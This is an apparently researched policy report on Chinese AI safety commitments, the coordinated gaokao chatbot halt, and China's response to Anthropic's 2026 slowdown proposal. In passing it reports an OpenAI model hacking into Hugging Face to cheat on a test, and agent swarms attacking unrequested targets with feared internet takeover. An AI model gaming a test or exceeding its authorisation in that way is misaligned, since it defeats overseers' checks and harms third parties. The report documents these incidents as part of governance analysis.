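The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed how often Chinese developers publish any such results. It examined 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

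| What the developer published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Some safety information, but no such result | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing on safety that the reviewers could find | 813 | 94.9% |

The result was available by the day of release for only nine of the 31 models. These figures make the companies look somewhat worse than they should, because the period starts more than three years before the AIIA commitments, the companies may have run tests privately, and two of the nine developers, Moonshot and StepFun, never signed. The AIIA commitments also require companies to test models but not to publish the results. They do require companies to tell the public about possible risks, so a signatory that has released a model since December 2024 with no safety information at all has probably not kept that promise.

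The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, with Mistral ranked last. xAI and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments, so a company can evidently promise to stop at a threshold and still have poor safety practices in other respects. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global rather than a regional problem.

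Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that Zhipu said in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test. Zhipu released the model in stages, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026), and anyone could download the weights by the autumn. Zhipu may have done this because the model had crossed a company threshold for hacking ability and it needed time to add safeguards, but it might also have had commercial or official reasons to wait. The first explanation would be much more convincing if there were a threshold that Zhipu had published before August and test results showing that GLM-5.3 crossed it.

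### Who could check a model before release

Several Chinese institutions have the skill to test frontier models. CAICT has built a large set of safety tests with more than 30 other organisations. In July 2025 it tested 15 code-writing models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Zhang and colleagues add that the remaining two were high risk. One of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

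CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a model after a bad result. CAICT is also in an awkward position as a judge, because it wrote the commitments, runs the alliance whose members signed them and belongs to a ministry that promotes the AI industry. It used the AIIA to recruit companies for its 2026 tests, which suggests that it still depends on their cooperation. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that state bodies had also started work on a new safety benchmark for large models by July 2026. The concerns Chen mentions, data leaks and false answers, are quite different from the risks behind the Seoul thresholds.

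The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further on those risks. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and supervision before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The risks covered include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and AI that copies itself or does AI research without control. The two organisations also tested 18 leading models against these lines.

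The framework therefore has the stopping point that the AIIA commitments lack, but it is a template for companies to copy, and publishing it did not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory also trains its own frontier models. Triolo, writing in the notes by Graylin and colleagues, points out that this gives it the expertise to judge other developers' models but also makes it their potential competitor. Alibaba might reasonably hesitate to give it an unreleased model. The laboratory has no clear legal right to demand one and no evident way of making regulators act on its findings.

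CnAISDA has even less power. It was founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is based at Tsinghua University and brings together CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has said publicly that CnAISDA's founders had government support. But AI Frontiers found that in 2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and that it served mainly to represent China abroad.

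The CAC has power over releases, but its filing tests mostly concern content. The institutions that know how to test a model for dangerous abilities would have to ask the developer for access, or ask an agency to require it. METR, an American organisation that does this kind of testing, also relies on agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before release.

China's many open-weight models are easier to check after release because anyone with enough computing power can download and test them without permission. Concordia AI, which runs a public monitor of frontier AI risks, reported in August 2026 that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But for an open-weight model, such a finding comes too late to prevent misuse. Testing released models also wouldn't help verify a pause in training, since a laboratory secretly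 training a model would not have released it yet.

### Convergence with the West, or compliance with Beijing

In an article for the Carnegie Endowment published a month after the AIIA companies signed, Singer describes the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers were converging. The pledge and the Seoul commitments both include promises on testing, transparency and safety teams, and some of the language is identical. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, and sees a pattern in which China launches its own version of an international idea shortly before joining the original. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks organised by Britain.

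Singer also plausibly suggests that the thresholds are missing because the government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and did not want to appear to be starting another crackdown on technology companies. If so, the gap reflects official caution about regulation, and individual companies might have been willing to promise more. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached several Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer doubts that those that did not sign simply lacked interest. Singer hoped that more would sign around the Paris summit. The three that had signed by then were all smaller than Alibaba and less prominent than DeepSeek, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed by late 2025.

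Graylin and colleagues came back from the July 2026 Shanghai conference with the less hopeful view that laboratories treat safety as compliance. Developers there already considered the existing rules a burden, and losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. If this view is right, a company signed the AIIA commitments for much the same reason that it files a chatbot with the CAC, and the commitments are unlikely to make it hold back a profitable model.

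The case for convergence is strong for the texts and the research institutions, but much weaker for the companies' conduct. Most of what is known about that conduct fits the compliance account, since the companies supplied examples when CAICT asked for them but seldom published test results that no one required. Still, Graylin and colleagues were reporting conversations at one conference, and a laboratory leader who complains about paperwork may also worry about dangerous models. DeepSeek's unpublished tests, if the report of them is right, went beyond the filing rules, though officials could have asked for those too.

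Pressure on companies to do more has grown since then. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. In November 2026 an expert programme of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026). For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. It also recommends ways for outsiders to check whether companies keep their safety commitments.

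People from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and CAICT contributed to the report, although it does not represent their employers' positions. All five companies have signed the AIIA commitments. If they adopted the report's recommendations, four would accept thresholds for the first time, and MiniMax would do what it promised when it signed the Seoul commitments.

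## Two occasions when rival Chinese companies held back together

A pause deal needs competitors to hold back at the same time, which the safety commitments do not require. Chinese technology companies did this at least twice in 2025, though over much smaller matters. In June the makers of the leading chatbots stopped them from answering photographed questions while students sat the national college entrance exam. In August three food delivery companies promised to end "disorderly competition" after months of outspending each other on discounts. The chatbot makers kept to the exam halt and repeated it in 2026. The food delivery pledges had much less visible effect.

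The two cases are evidence about how Chinese rivals coordinate, but they provide little evidence about whether those rivals would give up a more capable model. Neither case involved a catastrophic risk or the development of an AI model. The chatbot makers switched off a feature of finished products during the exam and could keep training new models throughout.

### The exam halt

The exam, known as the *gaokao*, is often a Chinese student's only way to impress a university, and about 13.4 million people took it in 2025. Exam sites ban phones, but a candidate with a hidden camera could send a question to someone outside, who could get an answer from a chatbot and send it back.

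Companies closed this route in slightly different ways, according to *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025). Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi turned off photo recognition during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but would not answer questions about a test paper. Qwen told users the service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June. DeepSeek also told users its service was unavailable during those hours, the Arab Times reported.

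The halt inconvenienced some people who had nothing to do with the exam, including university students, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025).

In 2026 the companies held back together again, for an exam with 12.9 million registered candidates. Southern Metropolis Daily's *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？记者在考点实测！* (2026) describes how two reporters outside a school in Shenzhen sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper at 8:30 on the first morning, before the exam began. The reporter with an iPhone got a message that the function was closed to keep the exam fair and would reopen after each paper. The one with a Huawei phone got a message saying only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. After the exam started, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek refused the same screenshot.

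| Chatbot | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Accepted photos, refused test papers | Refused a mock paper |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Accepted photos, refused test papers | Refused a mock paper |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Photo recognition off | Refused a mock paper |
| DeepSeek | Told users the service was unavailable | Refused a mock paper |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Photo recognition off | Reported as restricted |
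| Wenxin (Baidu) | Not named in these reports | Reported as restricted |

Besides photos, the 2026 halt covered the analysis of exam questions and the writing of essays, according to *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (2026), a commentary on the state news portal China.com.cn. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that homework apps for schoolchildren also took part, but that users could still ask everyday questions.

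### Whether a regulator ordered the halt

None of this coverage cites a published order to AI companies in either year. China.com.cn calls the halt technical self-discipline. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), an article from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, says the companies acted voluntarily but adds that many people saw the halt as coordinated.

Lightning News's *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”* (2026), a commentary from a Shandong broadcaster, calls the halt an industry consensus and ties it to a document in which five government departments demanded action against AI-assisted cheating. The document appears to be the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which four other agencies also signed. One item in the plan calls for preventing fraud, academic misconduct and "exam-oriented 'rat races'" involving AI. That item doesn't require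 anyone to switch off a chatbot, and the plan dates from April 2026, ten months after the first halt.

Ding notes that in May 2025 the education ministry told students not to submit AI-generated answers in homework and tests. *广东公安推出护航平安高考28项措施 严防AI“助考”等新型作弊手段* (张, 2026) summarises 28 measures that Guangdong's police announced for the 2026 exam. Police would look for smart glasses connected to AI models, suspend blasting within five kilometres of exam sites and work with navigation companies on traffic warnings. The summary includes no request to the companies that run the models.

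Still, some signs suggest that officials spoke to the companies in private. A 2025 message from Doubao, quoted by the Arab Times, attributed the suspension to "relevant requirements" without naming them. Chinese companies often use such wording when they follow official guidance, although ByteDance might have meant the exam's own rules. In April 2026 the CAC, which decides whether a chatbot may serve the public, joined the education and public security ministries at a conference on exam security. Asia Business Daily reports that the agencies planned to crack down on high-tech cheating.

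Reporters also asked the companies about their plans shortly before the 2026 exam. China Daily's *“高考期间AI工具将禁用”?豆包、元宝等回应* (2026) relays the answers that Red Star News, a news outlet in Sichuan, got on 26 May:

- Doubao's customer service expected photo-answering to be disabled but had not yet received notice.
- Baidu had received no notice of restrictions on Wenxin.
- A Tencent employee said that Yuanbao had declined to answer exam questions the year before.
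- An employee of iFlytek had no firm information but thought that every large model would probably have limits.

Three days later, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that all the main platforms it had contacted would apply "special controls". The platforms may have received a notice during those three days, or CCTV may have merged several vaguer answers into one. It is also unclear who was supposed to send the notice. The City News Service (2026) translates Baidu as saying it had received no "directives", which suggests a government order, but the Chinese word, 通知, could equally mean a memo from another department at Baidu.

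Unpublished official guidance is the most likely explanation for the first halt, because at least five competitors imposed similar limits for the same few days. By 2026 the companies may hardly have needed an instruction. The iFlytek employee expected limits without having heard of any, and a company that had taken part once would have had trouble explaining why it was now helping people cheat. It would be easier to tell whether officials had given instructions if a well-known chatbot had kept answering, but there are no reports of one that did.

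### The food delivery pledges

JD.com entered food delivery in February 2025 and challenged Meituan, the market leader. Alibaba, which already owned the delivery service Ele.me, expanded in that market the same spring through its shopping app Taobao. All three attracted customers with discounts that they partly funded.

On 13 May the State Administration for Market Regulation and four other party and government bodies, including the CAC, announced that they had summoned the three platforms. They told the companies to compete fairly and protect consumers, restaurants and couriers. Seven weeks later, Alibaba announced 50 billion yuan of new subsidies over 12 months. Discounts peaked on the first two weekends of July, and Meituan reported 150 million orders in one day.

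The market regulator summoned the three platforms again on 18 July and told them to regulate their promotions and compete "rationally". On 1 August, all three published pledges to resist disorderly competition. None of the pledges capped discounts or total spending, so it would have been difficult to show that a company had broken its pledge.

The companies' quarterly results give a rough idea of what happened next. The table shows their spending on sales and marketing, in billions of yuan.

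| Company | April–June 2025 | July–September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 53.2 | 66.5 | +25% |
| Meituan | 22.5 | 34.3 | +52% |
| JD.com | 27.0 | 21.1 | −22% |
| Total | 102.7 | 121.9 | +19% |

These figures cover whole companies, so they include advertising for other businesses. They also leave out discounts that the companies subtract from revenue instead of counting as marketing. The later quarter includes July, before the pledges, when discounts were at their highest. JD.com's fall is partly seasonal, since its largest shopping festival is in June. The operating loss of its division that includes food delivery rose slightly, from 14.8 billion yuan to 15.7 billion.

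Even so, these results show little sign of a truce. Meituan's main division, which includes food delivery, went from an operating profit of 3.7 billion yuan in the second quarter to a loss of 14.1 billion in the third. The pledges may have ended some of the most extreme offers, but company-wide totals would not show that. In November Alibaba told investors that its loss per order had halved since July and August, but it credited larger orders and more efficient delivery.

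In January 2026 the office of the State Council's committee on monopolies and unfair competition opened an investigation into the food delivery market and complained that platforms were still competing through subsidies and low prices.

### Why the exam halt held better

Joint restraint is easier to keep up when it lasts for a short, fixed period, anyone can observe whether the participants are complying, an authority has power over all of them, and each loses little by taking part. The exam halt met all four conditions.

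| Condition | Exam halt | Food delivery pledges | Pause in training frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, fixed period | A few hours at a time, over by 10 June | No end date | Probably months, perhaps with no agreed end |
| Observable conduct | Anyone could test a chatbot with a photo | Customers saw their own discounts, not total spending | Training happens inside data centres |
| Shared authority | Chinese regulators | Chinese regulators | Chinese regulators for Chinese companies, none for Chinese and American ones together |
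| Low cost to each company | A few functions, briefly | Lost orders if a rival kept discounting | A later model, and perhaps a lost lead |

How much a company stood to lose by holding back alone probably explains most of the difference between the two cases. If Kimi had been the only chatbot to refuse exam questions in June 2025, Moonshot would have lost a little traffic for four days. If Kimi had been the only one to answer them, it might have gained some users, but a single photographed exam paper could have caused a national scandal. Moonshot had good reason to halt whatever its rivals did, so the episode shows little about whether the companies could trust each other.

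Food delivery was a real test of whether rivals could hold back together, because each stood to lose customers if it stopped alone. Suppose Meituan and Alibaba each spent 10 billion yuan a quarter on discounts and split the orders evenly. If both stopped, each would save 10 billion and probably keep its share. If only Meituan stopped, it would save the same amount but lose customers to Alibaba, and some might not come back. Each company would therefore want to keep spending until it was sure the other had stopped. A pause in AI training creates the same problem, since a developer that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to one that carries on.

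An authority over all the participants can solve this problem by punishing whoever breaks the promise, but only if it wants something specific. During the exam, officials could tell whether a chatbot was answering test questions, and nobody in government wanted it to. In food delivery, the regulator objected to "disorderly" discounts while the government was also trying to get consumers to spend more. It summoned the companies twice and still did not set a limit. Official policy on AI is at least as divided. TC260 warns about loss of control in the same framework that makes AI development the first priority. If Beijing merely told its laboratories to develop AI "rationally", they would probably respond much as the delivery companies did.

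The exam halt was also unusually easy to check. Two reporters with phones could do it in a few minutes, although the Huawei user's error message shows that a deliberate refusal can look like a technical fault. Checking a training pause would require access to data centres or reliable information about what their chips were doing.

Even the exam halt applied only to services the companies ran themselves. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, so an accomplice with a powerful enough computer could have run a downloaded copy during the exam, and neither company could have switched it off. This hardly mattered for a few days, since most cheats would have used an app. It would matter more in a pause of several months, because other developers could keep improving models the participants had already published.

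## The September 2026 slowdown proposal and China's answer

Chinese regulators can get every major chatbot in China to refuse exam questions, but nobody has similar authority over Chinese and American developers together, so they could slow down jointly only by agreement. In 2026, the heads of several American developers began calling for a slowdown. Chinese officials and state media attacked the most detailed proposal within two days, but China's leading AI laboratories do not appear to have answered it.

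### From a conditional offer to a plan

On 4 June, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, set out its conditions for a pause in *When AI builds itself*. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. That had not happened yet, but Anthropic thought it could happen before most institutions were ready. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

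Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option" of a pause, and expected to join one if other developers near the frontier also stopped "in a verifiable manner", a less definite position than the headline of CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) suggests. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and CNA singled out the United States and China as the countries that mattered most. Each laboratory would also need to check that the others had stopped, which Anthropic admitted would be hard, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and a laboratory that secretly carried on could take the lead. If one laboratory stopped alone, it would mainly change who was in front.

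In July the public learned that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on a test. Hajdari reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories then signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry. The US government could regulate their employers but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, days after one of the company's researchers resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. In January, he had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and said he could not see how to convince them to stop. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) calls the September essay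 a turning point.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

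By "pacing" he did not mean that companies should stop training models. He wanted them to advance slowly enough to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, including to its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
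3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, called the first step a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House was much less interested, and President Trump said the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins".

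Chinese companies have no role of their own in this plan, because the second step is for companies in democracies and the third is for governments. In June Anthropic had written about laboratories in several countries agreeing to stop, but by September Amodei was treating Beijing as the one to negotiate with. That makes sense if the party-state decides how fast Chinese developers go. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a few days later the American congressman Ro Khanna instead asked Chinese laboratories directly to help pace frontier AI development.

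### What Amodei wanted from China

Amodei described several levels of agreement that world leaders might reach, from most to least feasible. The table lists them beside the closest provisions in China's rules.

| Level | What each country would accept | Closest Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | No use of AI for obviously dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | Content rules that probably cover weapons instructions but set no test for them |
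| Testing | Tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons before release, possibly through a global standards body | Filing before release, with tests that mostly concern content |
| Speed limit | A limit on how fast AI can improve itself | A non-binding framework that warns about self-improvement |

A Chinese company could follow the narrow ban without asking anyone. It could also run its own tests for dangerous abilities, but it would probably need official permission to send an unreleased model to a foreign standards body. A speed limit would be the hardest to check, because it applies to research inside the company.

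Amodei thought each country would sacrifice little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so could make AI much safer. He compared such a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but still left each country with a deterrent.

In the same essay, he asked Washington to tighten controls on China by refusing to sell it powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and by cracking down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the United States ...". These passages dominated the Chinese response.

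### How officials and state media answered

The party-run Global Times responded first, in an editorial on 13 September. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of provisions for containing China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). When a reporter asked about the essay the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

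It is less clear what the commerce ministry was answering. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), citing the Global Times, reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". ABC News mentions the ministry only in connection with distillation, which American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of the week before. The ministry dismissed that accusation as groundless. It may have addressed both the essay and the accusation, or its remarks about the accusation may have been mistaken for a response to the essay.

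The ministries objected to Amodei's motives and to the chip controls, but neither is reported to have addressed his levels of agreement. It is therefore unclear whether Beijing would accept a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Chinese officials take some of the risks seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports that China is drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Jensen Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia and opposed Amodei's proposal, therefore exaggerated when he said that nobody in China talks about AI catastrophe.

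Senior Chinese scientists gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong around the beginning of December. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents. Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's concerns about self-improving AI, so their positions are closer than the headlines suggest, although Gao was not speaking for the government.

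Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, gave the Global Times a reason for doing so, arguing that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology business. Foreigners make much the same argument about DeepSeek.

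Anthropic and the US government were openly disagreeing, however. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, thought that both sides wanted to contain China. They may have been right about the shared aim, but Amodei was publicly asking for a policy his government did not want. No leading Chinese laboratory has disagreed as publicly with Beijing over the proposal.

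### Huawei's reply and the laboratories' silence

Huawei gave the only clear response from a major Chinese company. At its annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September, a journalist asked Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), Huawei's rotating chairman, about the American calls to slow down. Xu replied that American developers had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were. He said they might see risks that Chinese developers could not, so Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the same risks.

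IT Home's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) gives more of Xu's answer, from a record that Huawei published on 5 October. Xu added that most Chinese models were open source, which made their progress easier for outsiders to follow. He thought Chinese developers might come to agree with the Americans once they had caught up, and that China needed to balance developing AI with managing its risks.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab accepts part of this, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their work is closer to the frontier. That doesn't mean Chinese developers should hurry. If they can recognise a danger only after building a model that has it, and they publish the model's weights as usual, they may discover the danger too late to withdraw the model. They could also learn from American incident reports without repeating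 the incidents.

Xu's answer differed from the official one in allowing that the Americans might be seeing real dangers, while the Global Times treated their warnings as a commercial tactic. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI危機丨華為* (2026) also reports him saying that entrepreneurs want both governments to stay out of the market. Still, his main conclusion suited Beijing, and it suited Huawei, which supplies much of China's AI computing equipment. His reply shows that an executive could discuss the slowdown in public, but it doesn't show whether an executive could have supported it.

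Coverage of the episode contains no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba or their founders. One of them may have commented somewhere reporters missed, but a clear endorsement from any of the four companies would probably have made news.

Zhipu's silence is the most interesting because its founder, Tang Jie, had talked about the pace of AI all summer. In June Musk predicted that Chinese AI would match Anthropic's Fable model in the first quarter of 2027, and Tang answered "Won't take that long" (新智元, *清华唐杰正面硬刚马斯克*, 2026). On 11 July he sent staff a letter listing three priorities: long tasks, fully autonomous systems of agents, and AI that evolves by itself (36Kr, *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信*, 2026).

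Zhipu had raised HK$31.4 billion two days before the letter and planned to spend it by the end of 2027. Zhipu's two-year plan puts resources into "complete self-training" and safety governance, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). Zhipu therefore planned to build the kind of system that Amodei's speed limit would restrict, while also working on controlling it. The letter suggests that Tang would have had commercial reasons to dislike the proposal even if Beijing had welcomed it, though it was written two months before the essay and so was not a reply.

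The silence has several other plausible explanations. The foreign ministry had spoken by 14 September, and a founder who praised the essay would have contradicted the ministry. Attacking the essay might have worried foreign customers who care about safety. Officials may have asked the laboratories to leave the matter to them, though there are no reports of this. Perhaps nobody asked the laboratories for comment. Xu was answering a question at a press conference, and Amodei's plan did not invite Chinese companies to do anything.

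The silence is therefore poor evidence that the laboratories oppose a slowdown, and equally poor evidence that officials stopped them from supporting one. In July 2025 a co-founder of StepFun signed a call for verifiable limits on AI behaviour, so Chinese founders have been able to support such ideas in public. But that call was an international statement by scientists, while the slowdown proposal came from an American company that also wanted to cut off China's chips. The silence is still a practical problem for an American developer looking for a partner, because none of these four laboratories has publicly said on what terms it would slow down.

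### Whether the slowdown would be containment

The Chinese objection is strongest against the slowdown and the chip controls combined. A limit on everyone's progress preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, and chip controls then slow only China. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained in the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked more neutrally what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was restricting China's access to computing power.

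Events since then have strengthened this objection. The American rule of 19 November on renting computing power to Chinese companies was the kind of crackdown Amodei had asked for, so China faced tighter restrictions before the two countries had agreed to any slowdown.

Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) also questions the motives behind the essay, noting that it appeared a day after reports that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company was also buying computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders wanted to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai had noticed a similar coincidence in June, when Anthropic's statement closely followed a confidential filing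 for the share sale, according to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

None of this makes the dangers less real. Amodei did not propose to stop training, so buying computing power does not contradict his plan, but it does make his sincerity harder to judge. By December, he and Altman had both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The delay is a modest sacrifice, but evaluators inside the company could at least check it.

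Whether a speed limit would preserve the American lead depends on who is moving faster. Suppose an American developer is six steps ahead of a Chinese one and advances 12 steps a year. The table compares the gap after a year with no limit and after a year with both developers limited to eight steps.

| Chinese developer's speed without a limit | Gap after a year, no limit | Gap after a year, limit of eight steps |
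|---|---|---|
| 15 steps a year | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| 7 steps a year | 11 steps | 7 steps |

If the Chinese developer is catching up, the limit stops it from doing so. If it is falling behind, the limit mostly slows the American developer, so China does better with the limit than without it.

Chinese commentators have given different accounts of how far China trails the United States in AI. The Global Times cited a Stanford report that put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent, which suggests that China is catching up. Xu thought Chinese developers were too far behind to see the dangers. Both could be right, because the Stanford figure compares public models and American laboratories may have much better unreleased ones. If Xu is right, and AI is speeding up its own development mainly in the United States, Amodei's speed limit would initially restrain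 American companies more than Chinese ones.

Amodei's side can also defend the chip controls. Anthropic had warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. On this view, the controls let American companies slow down without losing their lead. There is also a precedent for combining controls with agreements, since Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the years when Washington and Moscow were signing missile treaties. But those treaties capped both arsenals, whereas a chip shortage would hold back only China, on top of any agreed slowdown.

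The objection is therefore convincing against a speed limit that comes with chip controls and no compensation, but much weaker against the first two levels. Agreeing that nobody should use AI to make biological weapons would not set China back in the race, and joint testing would delay American models as well as Chinese ones.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments had already held talks on AI safety before the essay, as Hajdari notes. They discussed it again when Xi visited Trump in Washington in late September, but did not adopt Amodei's plan. Afterwards they announced a new dialogue on AI risks and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

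An incident channel would be useful after an event like the one at Hugging Face, and it wouldn't require either country to slow down. Gong thought the two sides still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. In early December, the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who might have followed up on them, did not appear to have met about them at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

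Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. None of these announcements limits how fast a company may train its next model.

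On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low", then added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

He considered another kind of global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would adopt security and export measures that constrained China, and China would limit its own AI development because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party. In that scenario, chip shortages and party orders would slow Chinese laboratories, and neither would count as restraint by the companies themselves. Chinese critics could also quote the part about constraining China as proof that they had been right about containment.

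## Whether a Chinese company's restraint can be separated from state policy

In the global slowdown that Amodei considered more realistic, Chinese laboratories would slow down because the party told them to. A laboratory might also slow down for its own reasons, and a foreign developer would want to know why it had slowed down. The table compares seven cases on the four questions.

| Case | Who decided? | Could the company have refused? | Could the state have reversed it? | Could an outsider check it? |
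|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing before release | The CAC | Only by not serving the Chinese public | Yes | Approvals yes, refusals and delays no |
| Passports at DeepSeek | Executives, perhaps after official advice | Unknown | Probably | No, the evidence is unnamed sources |
| Training on Huawei chips | Officials advised, DeepSeek chose | Yes, it went back to Nvidia | Probably, with a firmer instruction | Only through press reports |
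| Sale of Manus to Meta | The state planning commission's review office | No | Yes, the office undid the sale | Yes, the order is public |
| AIIA safety commitments | A ministry's research academy wrote them, companies signed | Probably, since Moonshot and StepFun did not sign | Probably | Signatures yes, most conduct no |
| Exam halt | Probably officials | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, with a phone |
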